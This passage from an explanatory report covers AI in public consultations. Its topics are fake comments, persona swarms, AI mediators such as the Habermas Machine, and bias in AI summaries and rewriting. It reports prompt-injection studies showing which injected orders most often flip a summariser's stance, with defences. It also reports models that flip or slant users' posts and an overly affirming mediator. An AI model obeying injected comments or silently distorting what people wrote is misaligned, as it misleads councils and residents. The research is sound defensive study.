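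CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign, so the evidence of misused names is stronger than the evidence of AI writing. The difference hardly matters to the board, since a letter that its supposed author never saw is misleading whether a person or AI wrote it. It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. The consultant who ran the campaign said they made "a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article about the platform. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked in March 2026 for a formal investigation. The Sierra Club, which supports the rules, sent their letter.

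### Simulated public agreement

Invented people can also distort a consultation without taking part in it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) warns of "swarms" of AI personas that keep their identities for months, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adjust to the reactions they get. If residents see hundreds of apparent neighbours praising the tram line, some will conclude that most people want it and move towards that view. Identity checks won't detect this influence, because these residents will give the council their real names and sincere opinions.

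Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus, and they expect it to make people's judgements less independent, among other harms. If n people independently estimate the tram's cost, each with error variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n, so a large crowd can be very accurate. If a shared influence gives their errors a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). When ρ is 0.1, the average of a thousand estimates is about as reliable as the average of ten independent ones, so a tool that treats all thousand as independent will report far more certainty than it should.

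The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, and the main historical case it discusses is a reason to be cautious about its conclusions. During Russia's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. AI may also make swarms harder to find, because detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and a language model can vary each account's wording and timing.

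### Real participants who exaggerate

A real resident can distort the result by overstating a view to pull the group towards it. How well this works depends on how the tool combines the answers. Suppose five residents honestly rate the tram at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the tool reports the mean, 50. If the resident at 70 claims to be at 100, the mean rises to 56, but the median (the middle answer) stays at 50. Someone who wants the median close to their own view cannot gain by misreporting, because they can only move it by giving an answer on the other side of it, which moves it further from their view. The median gives much less protection against invented people, though. Adding three fake residents at 100 to the honest answers would raise it from 50 to 80. The median also does not reflect how much each person has at stake.

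In rating data, exaggeration and strong feeling both produce many answers at the ends of the scale. To help tell them apart, an assessor can compare the answers with those that similar people give in an anonymous survey where nothing depends on the result, or check whether the extremes appear only on the question the group is about to decide. Free-text summaries have no formula to inspect, and an AI summariser may give more space to whoever sounds angriest. An assessor can test for this by rewriting one comment in stronger words, without changing its content, and running the summary again.

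People can also exaggerate how many others they speak for. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the website where US federal agencies consult the public, could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. When Marcum and Haddad tried this, one proposal's count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules, when the true figure was about 164,000. Such claims create a gap between the number of comments submitted and the number published. After the government removed the question from the form, that gap stayed fairly steady, even during a heated consultation about the census.

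Inflated comment counts probably influence the news more than agencies' rules. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that the few comments that could improve a rule are easily lost in a large total.

### Instructions aimed at the summariser

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and residents' comments as text, and may follow a comment phrased as an instruction. Access controls cannot keep such comments out, since a consultation has to accept submissions from residents.

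In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) measured how often this succeeds. The data came from the 2023 British experiment with the Habermas Machine, in which small groups wrote opinions on subjects such as the minimum wage and climate change. For 62 yes-or-no questions, seven small models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and a Swiss university project wrote a group statement from three to six real opinions, then wrote it again after an attack text had replaced one of those opinions. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or taking no clear side. Gudiño-Rosero kept only cases where the model had matched the majority view without the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

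Attacks worked best when the group had no clear majority. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79.2% of these unclear statements into agreement, compared with 58% of those that had started as disagreement. Attacks against a proposal turned 49.2% of the unclear statements into disagreement, compared with 35.3% of those that had started as agreement. Every model was more vulnerable on the unclear cases, so these tools are weakest on contested questions, which are the ones a council is most likely to want help with.

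Direct orders, and claims that agreement was impossible, worked best. Emotional appeals, false authorities and invented statistics, which are closer to ordinary exaggeration, worked less well. The attacks seem to have worked more through the models' instruction-following than through persuasion. In nearly all the models, the same kinds of attack also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that want independence from the UK.

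These rates probably overstate the effect of the injected instruction. Each attack replaced a genuine opinion, so in a group split three to two it also removed a vote. Replacing that opinion with an honest opposing one might sometimes have changed which side the statement favoured too. Larger models may also resist injected instructions better.

Gudiño-Rosero tested defences on one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model that screened the comments caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet it only reduced the share of shifted statements from 57.9% to 47.7%. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have had another cause, probably that such models are bad at counting who is on which side. Converting each opinion into a label (for, against or unclear) with a short list of reasons lowered the rate to 41.6%. Training the model to count the labels and work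 out the majority before it wrote anything helped most, cutting the rate to 20.2%. A model without this training that used a calculator for the count reached 29.6%.

The full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements even when there was no attack, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare. Reducing opinions to labels and bullet points also loses nuance, and attackers can study any detector that is public.

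Operators can look for injection by removing each comment in turn and generating the summary again. If removing one comment reverses the summary's position, a person should read that comment. Models give slightly different answers each time, so the operator should first run the full set several times to see how much the summary varies when nothing is removed. This takes little computation with five comments, but with ten thousand the operator would have to remove them in batches.

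### Countermeasures and their costs

Identity checks make it harder to invent participants, but they reduce privacy. Westwood compares them to the age checks on adult websites, and notes that they are a particular worry in surveys on sensitive topics and that a verified person can still let a bot answer. Identity checks also exclude residents who lack documents or do not trust the council with them. A separate body could confirm that someone lives in the city and pass on only that fact, but residents would then have to trust that body. Puzzles designed to tell people from machines are less intrusive, but Westwood warns that they can screen out people with less education and non-native speakers.

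Random selection protects better against fake participants, because they cannot volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI is a much greater threat to surveys that anyone can join than to those that choose their participants in advance, and that face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the threat. But interviews are slow and expensive, which makes them hard to run at scale. With random selection, many people decline the invitation, and a resident whose house stands beside the planned track may never receive one. A selected participant who answers at home can still paste in a chatbot's opinion.

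Limits on how often each person can comment help stop a few people from dominating, but they do little without identity checks, because someone with a hundred accounts gets a hundred times the allowance. If the operator applies the limit to each internet connection instead, families and library users have to share one allowance. Limits also give an association that speaks for thousands of members no more comments than a single resident.

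Publishing the input lets outsiders search for duplicates, rerun the summary and find letters signed with their own names. The Los Angeles Times relied on public records requests to trace the Californian comments. But publishing names lets neighbours and employers see what people wrote, and withholding them prevents people from discovering that a stranger has signed for them. One compromise is to publish the comments without names and send each supposed author a private link to theirs, although the mayor's campaign could still read the published comments.

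Some designs reduce the gain from cheating. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour platforms where participants vote on short statements, because submitting more text gives no advantage there, although fake accounts can still vote. A council can also use an open call for comments only to collect arguments, since a good objection to the tram's route is worth reading even if a machine wrote it. The council should survey a random sample of residents to estimate what share support the line.

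## Drafting a statement for the whole group

Even with genuine comments from real residents, a council needs a text it can act on. An AI mediator can write one in seconds. Residents then have to decide whether the AI's wording expresses what they think, and officials must judge how much weight to give their approval.

Google DeepMind named its mediator, the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine is a "caucus mediator", meaning it deals with each participant privately and the participants never talk to one another.

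### How the machine writes a statement

About five people each write a paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model turns the paragraphs into 16 candidate group statements. A second, much smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the statements. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning statement.

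It repeats this to produce several winners, which the participants then rank themselves. Each person writes a private critique of the statement that wins this vote. The language model uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised candidates, which go through the same two votes. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Both votes use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose the candidates for the tram line are A (build it as planned), B (build it with step-free stops) and C (spend the money on buses), and the model predicts these rankings:

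| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | B | A |

Each statement is one person's favourite, so counting first choices gives a tie. But Ben and Carla prefer B to A, and Amira and Ben prefer B to C, so B beats both by two to one. A statement that beats all the others wins, so the group sees B.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that among seven people A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2 and C beats A 4–3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. A reaches C through B with a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 5 to 4, and wins. The method is also useful because near-identical statements do not split the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

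An error in one ballot can change which statement wins. If the model swaps Ben's first and second choices, C beats both of the others and the group sees a statement against the tram.

### What the experiments found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed and tested the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement they wrote that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

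Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those written by amateurs. The paper's summary says raters also found them fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. The machine therefore did modestly better than amateurs, and only on first drafts, since this experiment had no critiques. The experiment shows little about how the machine would compare with a professional facilitator.

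In the other experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have valued a text more after working on it, so the researchers had another 50 groups compare machine revisions made with and without their critiques. The groups ranked the revisions made with their critiques higher.

To measure division, Tessler and colleagues took the difference between the share of a group that agreed with a claim and the share that disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person changing sides moves the score by 40. After the discussions the score was about eight points higher on average, which is roughly one extra person joining the majority for every five discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people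 who read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. Software converted every text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and placed it on a line between "yes" and "no". They then worked out which mix of majority and minority opinions would put the statement at that point. On average, minorities made up 29% of divided groups. Their weight was 0.29 in first drafts, matching their share of members, and 0.36 after critiques.

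This is good evidence that the machine does not simply favour the majority in small groups, but the measure is crude. A text's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. That place also depends more on which side a text favours than on the points it makes. "We cautiously support the tram" is closer to the opponents than "we support the tram", whether or not either statement mentions wheelchair users. Because 0.36 is an average, the minority could have had no influence in some groups.

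A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to mirror the UK population, produced similar gains in agreement. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not move. Groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" did not reliably move further in that direction, so the researchers found no sign that slanted drafts had caused the shifts. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so nobody knows how opinions would have moved without it.

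These results may not apply to other mediators. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The small model that predicted rankings had learned from thousands of real ones and outperformed a much larger general-purpose model. General models have improved greatly since that comparison, but a council that simply asks an ordinary chatbot for a consensus statement is using a different and less tested tool.

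### What the convergence shows

The rise in agreement has at least four possible explanations. Participants may have learned from one another's reasons, been persuaded by the draft, gone along with an apparent majority, or accepted wording vague enough to suit everyone.

People who only read one another's opinions did not converge, which is evidence against the idea that participants who saw a drafted statement converged simply by learning what others thought. They could still have learned from the draft, though, because a good draft may present other people's reasons more clearly than several hurried paragraphs do. The people who only read opinions also wrote no critiques, so they may have thought less about the question. An exploratory result suggests that this was not decisive, because groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's also converged without writing critiques.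 Private mediation may therefore produce the convergence whether a person or an AI does it.

The design cannot show whether people learned through the draft or were persuaded by it. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly had also moved further towards the other members' starting positions, but they may have endorsed it because they were already moving. A better test would take groups with similar opinions, randomly give them drafts that favour different positions, and measure whether each group's opinions shift towards its draft.

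Tessler and colleagues tested for conformity by checking whether people who saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found that they did not. Stronger evidence comes from the participants who read the whole group's opinions, because they could see which side was larger and still did not converge. Neither result rules out a subtler kind of pressure. A text that begins "We believe" and is written on the group's behalf may feel like a settled norm in a way that separate opinions do not. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the same text is one stranger's opinion.

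Vague wording could explain why people endorsed the drafts, but it doesn't explain well why their views converged. The researchers measured convergence with fixed claims such as "Taxes are too high", so people had to change their answers to the same question.

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds. After 60.3% of discussions, participants reported that their view had not changed, and after 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Many seem to have adopted the group's text while keeping their position, perhaps because the text was better written than theirs or left room for what they already thought. A council that treats such endorsements as agreement on policy will overestimate how much people agree.

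In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that people may also change their ratings on an opinion scale because they are tired or are deferring to a system that sounds authoritative. The 2024 participants gave their final ratings straight after about an hour of discussion, so the ratings do not show whether the agreement lasted.

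### How drafting produces false consensus

A summary can leave out the people who disagree. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how often this happens in summaries by 18 language models. It drew on 1,000 American opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. The people who gave these opinions also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. A model trained on human ratings of summaries scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

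Every model represented self-described minorities less well than it represented other people. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps look small because the researchers compressed the human ratings to fit a new scale. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the raters' original five-point scale. When the researchers identified unusual opinions with software instead of self-description, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002.

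There was little overlap between the people who felt they were in a minority and the people whose arguments were rare. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, which made their opinions easy to overlook. People with rare arguments usually did not know that their arguments were rare, so a facilitator who asks whether anyone feels left out would miss many of the people whom the summary leaves out.

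The judging model is imperfect (its correlation with human judgements is about 0.48), and some omissions do no harm. One of the rare opinions was about using AI to ferment kombucha, and a summary can leave that out. A wheelchair user's comment about the height of the tram platform may be just as rare, but that height determines whether some residents can use the tram at all. An assessor should therefore list the objections that could change the decision and check for each of them by hand.

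*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which systems could suppress minority views even though their summaries were similar in meaning, so comparing the overall meaning of two texts is not enough to show that a summary is fair. It can help to have a model work out how common each opinion is before it writes, though this is less reliable with small models. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) finds that the usual measures of summary quality also miss this kind of unfairness when models summarise parliamentary debates.

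These findings are compatible with the weight of 0.36 that the Habermas Machine gave to minorities. A lone dissenter in a group of five has a fifth of the votes on the drafts and can criticise the winning one, whereas someone whose comment goes into a plain summary with 1,000 others can neither vote on the summary nor criticise it.

Errors in predicting preferences can also distort the statement. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that the model might mispredict the preferences of people who struggle to explain their views or write in non-standard English. These people would then have less influence, even though the simulated election counts every ballot equally. The participants' own vote corrects some mistakes, but they can choose only among statements that have already won a simulated election.

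A related system gives a rough idea of how common such errors could be. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted people's support for policies from 45-minute interviews with an average accuracy of 82%. If a mediator were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would get all five members of a group right only 37% of the time (0.82⁵). Predicting a full ranking of 16 statements is harder, although the best statement may win despite some errors. Both teams favour showing people the predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes.

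Compromise wording can hide the dispute. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a tool that teaches people to find consensus, warns that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may win wide support but deserve a low score for quality. Employers and trade unions could both sign it and still disagree about what the wage should be. Tessler and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the size of the group, because statements that a machine generates to win the approval of thousands of people may be short and bland.

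Instructions to the model can make this worse. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a prompt telling a GPT model to choose a consensus statement that avoids "extreme or polarizing framing". If some residents want no tram at all, a model following this instruction could exclude their position before anyone votes. To check whether people agree on more than the wording, an assessor can ask supporters and opponents separately what the statement implies in a specific case, such as whether the council may sign the contract next month.

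For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest drafting in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could inspect every stage, which they cannot do with a single summary of 1,000 comments. But an objection from one table would have to be kept in all three drafts. If each draft has a 70% chance of keeping it, the objection reaches the final statement about 34% of the time (0.7³).

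A fluent first draft can also influence what the group discusses. The Habermas Machine revises the winning draft, so someone whose point is missing has to notice and add it back. The experiment with and without critiques shows that people can improve the text, but not how much a different first draft would have changed the result. An operator could test this by giving two groups of participants the same opinions but different first drafts, then comparing the final statements.

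### The critics and the designers

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues, as Wichers does, that the machine's design overvalues agreement. It adds that the design confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that the friction the machine removes helps people understand one another's values. The 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents more, so the machine may have produced wording people could accept without resolving the underlying tensions. Sætra also worries that people who think of AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. Another objection is that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026),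 the critic Volpe points out that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation.

The designers' 2026 paper uses "common ground" more broadly, to mean whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not personally believe it. It can take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y". Tessler and colleagues add that people may speak more freely in private, where other participants cannot judge them. They concede that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person. They want the machine to offer proposals for further discussion, not binding decisions. In their surveys, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and hardly any felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

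This works better as a plan for future mediators than as a defence of the one they tested. The machine learned from statements that people rated highly, so it would describe a disagreement openly only if participants liked statements that did so. In the surveys, people also reported how they felt about the process, which does not answer Sætra's question about how they felt towards one another. The critics argue from democratic theory and do not show that the same people would have done better face to face.

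Distrust of AI may cause as much trouble as excessive trust. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join deliberation if AI facilitated it, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any real AI output, and seeing some might have changed their minds. But if sceptics stay away, a mediator could report a consensus that holds only among people who are comfortable with AI.

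### Designs that keep disagreement visible

A council does not have to ask for a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with the opinion maps of Pol.is and with methods that choose a set of statements to represent the participants proportionally. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing such a set from participants' own statements, so that no model has to paraphrase them.

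A common standard for these sets is justified representation. Suppose 700 residents take part and the council will publish seven opinions, one for every 100 people. The standard requires that if at least 100 residents approve of the same opinion, at least one of them approves of something in the published set. This guarantee is weak because two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy it, which leaves the other five places open to anything. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection* therefore favours a stricter rule under which each published opinion represents about the same number of people. A group of 30 wheelchair users would be too small to have any guarantee under the basic standard, so the council would have to reserve a place for them or look for rare objections separately.

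AI can also prepare people for a discussion that they then hold without it. The reflection chatbot that Li and colleagues tested improved later group discussions by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the gain came from groups whose members disagreed. People who used the chatbot revised their opinions after the private conversation with it, whereas the others revised theirs after the group discussion. Other participants would therefore have less chance to challenge a slanted chatbot's influence before it took effect, so operators should test such a chatbot for directional bias even though it writes nothing for the group.

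Private preparation can backfire if the AI is too agreeable. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation. The AI affirmed what people said in 36.6% of its messages, and the human mediators did so in 18.9% of theirs. Afterwards, people who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while people who had talked to a human rated them as less important. The researchers took this as a sign of entrenchment and rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more. The comparison does not prove that affirmation caused the entrenchment, but affirmations are easy to count and worth monitoring.

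Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed their prototype, CONSIDER, for disputes such as abortion, where they see no principled middle ground, so it does not seek agreement. One AI agent helps the user state a position and the values behind it. Another writes a profile of someone with opposing values. A third argues from that profile and tries to find the source of the disagreement, such as a factual claim or which value should come first. Because the system fixes the profile in advance, this third agent is less likely to drift towards the user's framing out of sycophancy.

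Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER helps people understand their own views or their opponents'. At a seminar, 16 experts who tried it warned that users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched, or come to prefer arguing with an AI to arguing with people. They also warned that the AI opponents might represent only the narrow range of moral views that language models tend to produce.

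Fulay and colleagues asked how a decision process can keep the trust of people who lose, which political scientists call losers' consent. In their experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some had first told an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a map of other participants, arranged by predicted support, and explored the profiles of three people from across the range, which included recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

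Among people who had not given an interview, the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. The researchers found no meaningful effect on support for the policies, so people seem to have trusted the decision more without giving up their opposition to it. These people also showed more respect for other participants but were no more willing to talk to them. Among people who had given an interview, the effect on trust was only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so minded losing more.

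The researchers arranged every defeat and chose the profiles on each map to match, so supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This let them study how people react to losing, but it also means the map increased trust while misrepresenting the group. One participant wondered whether the vote percentages were real, then felt reassured when they heard their own voice among the recordings, which were genuine but not a representative selection. A mayor could use the same technique to win acceptance for a decision that most residents oppose. An operator can guard against this by having an independent auditor compare the displayed profiles with the full set of votes.

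## Rewriting and explaining what people say to each other

While an AI mediator writes one text for a whole group, other tools work on single messages. They suggest a politer reply, finish a sentence, polish a post or explain someone else's post. When the tram's supporters and opponents argue online, these tools can change both what each side writes and how the other side understands it.

### More civil arguments

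Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested one way such tools might help. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, GPT-3 intercepted some of one person's messages and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

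People whose partner received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats, and their willingness to respect opponents' views was 2.5 points higher. After four suggestions the gain in respect was about 6 points, but only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted that long. The people who received suggestions did not enjoy the conversation more, though their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. Neither group's views on gun laws changed more than those of people in unassisted chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

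The reworded messages contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. Argyle and colleagues checked whether the AI had changed the content by sorting messages into topics, such as background checks and school safety, and found the same mix before and after rewording. This check would miss a change of position within a topic. "We need background checks" and "I can see why people want background checks" would probably count as the same topic, but only the first is a demand. The stable views on gun laws suggest that the rewording didn't persuade people to change their minds, but they don't show whether the messages still expressed what their writers meant.

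### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant that suggests content as well as tone can change the writer's own opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

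People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey taken after the writing, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant moved survey opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

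Laziness explains only part of this effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the assistants still influenced the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant contradicted their own view, compared with 10% when it agreed with them.

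A later pair of experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, found similar effects among 2,582 people. Slanted suggestions about standardised tests moved writers' attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Attitudes changed less in another group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

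The second experiment measured people's opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks beforehand, and again found a shift towards the AI's side. Warning people about the AI's slant before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

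In all these experiments, the researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, so the results show what a dishonest operator could do, but not whether ordinary writing tools are also slanted.

### What ordinary rewriting changes

An editing tool can distort opinions in several ways. Suppose support for the tram is scored out of 100, and one resident's post in favour scores 70 while another's post against it scores 30. These invented scores show what readers might see after three different tools have edited the posts.

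| | Supporter's post | Opponent's post |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 |
| Exaggerating tool | 78 | 22 |
| Neutralising tool | 62 | 38 |
| One-sided tool | 78 | 38 |

There is evidence for all three patterns. Röttger and colleagues found exaggeration in their British experiments, where readers judged AI-assisted writers to be more extreme. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted readers' impressions by similar amounts. The distortion was smaller when the AI started from more of the writer's own words. Across 20 impressions, it averaged 10.5 points out of 100 when the AI knew only how strongly the writer agreed with a proposal, and 4.8 points when the AI rewrote a full paragraph.

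These distortions also made the texts more persuasive. In a follow-up with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and undetectable where it had changed them little.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found signs of neutralising. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an AI model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The type of task may also explain why this result differs from the British one. Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI a position to express, while some of the Americans asked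 it to write an essay on an open question.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, and moved most essays in a similar direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the cars' advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. After Claude Haiku edited the grammar, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that America was not ready.

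### Rewrites that favour one side

The one-sided pattern matters most for public opinion because it shifts the average, while exaggeration on opposite sides can cancel out. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for this pattern in nine language models from five families, using posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years before the company dropped it. The models had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

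To score the opinions, the researchers converted each text into numbers, as the Habermas Machine's designers had done. For each topic, they averaged the numbers for texts labelled as in favour and, separately, those labelled as against. They then scored each new text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on which average it resembled more. Each score combined five classifiers of this kind, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Together, the classifiers put about 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side.

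The bias of a single edit is the rewritten version's score minus the original's, or β = y − x. For example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry feminist post that scored 0.70 into a proud declaration that scored 0.97, a bias of about 0.26 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The researchers averaged β over balanced samples of supportive and critical texts. A model that only made everyone sound more certain would raise the supporters' scores and lower the opponents', so its average bias would be close to zero.

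All the models showed directional bias, and different families mostly leaned the same way on each topic. On the six topics taken from Twitter, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards "in favour" on everything except atheism. It favoured both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a simple left-wing or right-wing slant cannot explain the pattern. A preference for positive language might explain some of it. *CLEAR* (2025), which evaluates how language models rewrite arguments, warns that this preference could turn an argument against something into one in favour. But positive language does not always help the side in favour. Gemma turned 22% of arguments for the death penalty into posts against it, and almost never did the reverse.

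The main analysis left out rewrites that changed sides, because users would probably notice them and refuse to post them. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so with 19%. Both made the opposite change less than 1% of the time. At least some reversals happened because the model missed sarcasm. One post pretended to be alarmed about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and another model rewrote it as a sincere call for climate action.

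The scores measure opinion only roughly, because they reflect which side's writing a text resembles rather than how strongly its author holds a view. For example, a joke about becoming a vicar was scored as opposition to atheism. The classifiers were right only 82% of the time on feminism, so some apparent reversals may be scoring errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human raters.

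The researchers also checked whether a model's stated opinions predict its editing. Each model wrote a short statement on every topic, which the researchers scored in the same way. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in editing bias (0.41²). On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to make posts less favourable to it. An assessor who only asks a model for its political views will therefore miss much of the bias in its edits.

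### How a small bias could grow

Bias in one post may hardly matter, but millions of people can use the same tool. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a shared biased model could sway a whole population. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people influence one another's opinions. In each round, person i updates their opinion like this:

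xᵢ(t+1) = λ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ)·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's original opinion, from 0 to 1, and λ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to their neighbours' opinions. Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to neighbour j, and these shares add up to 1. The function f is the AI's alteration, so person i responds to f(xⱼ), the edited version of neighbour j's opinion.

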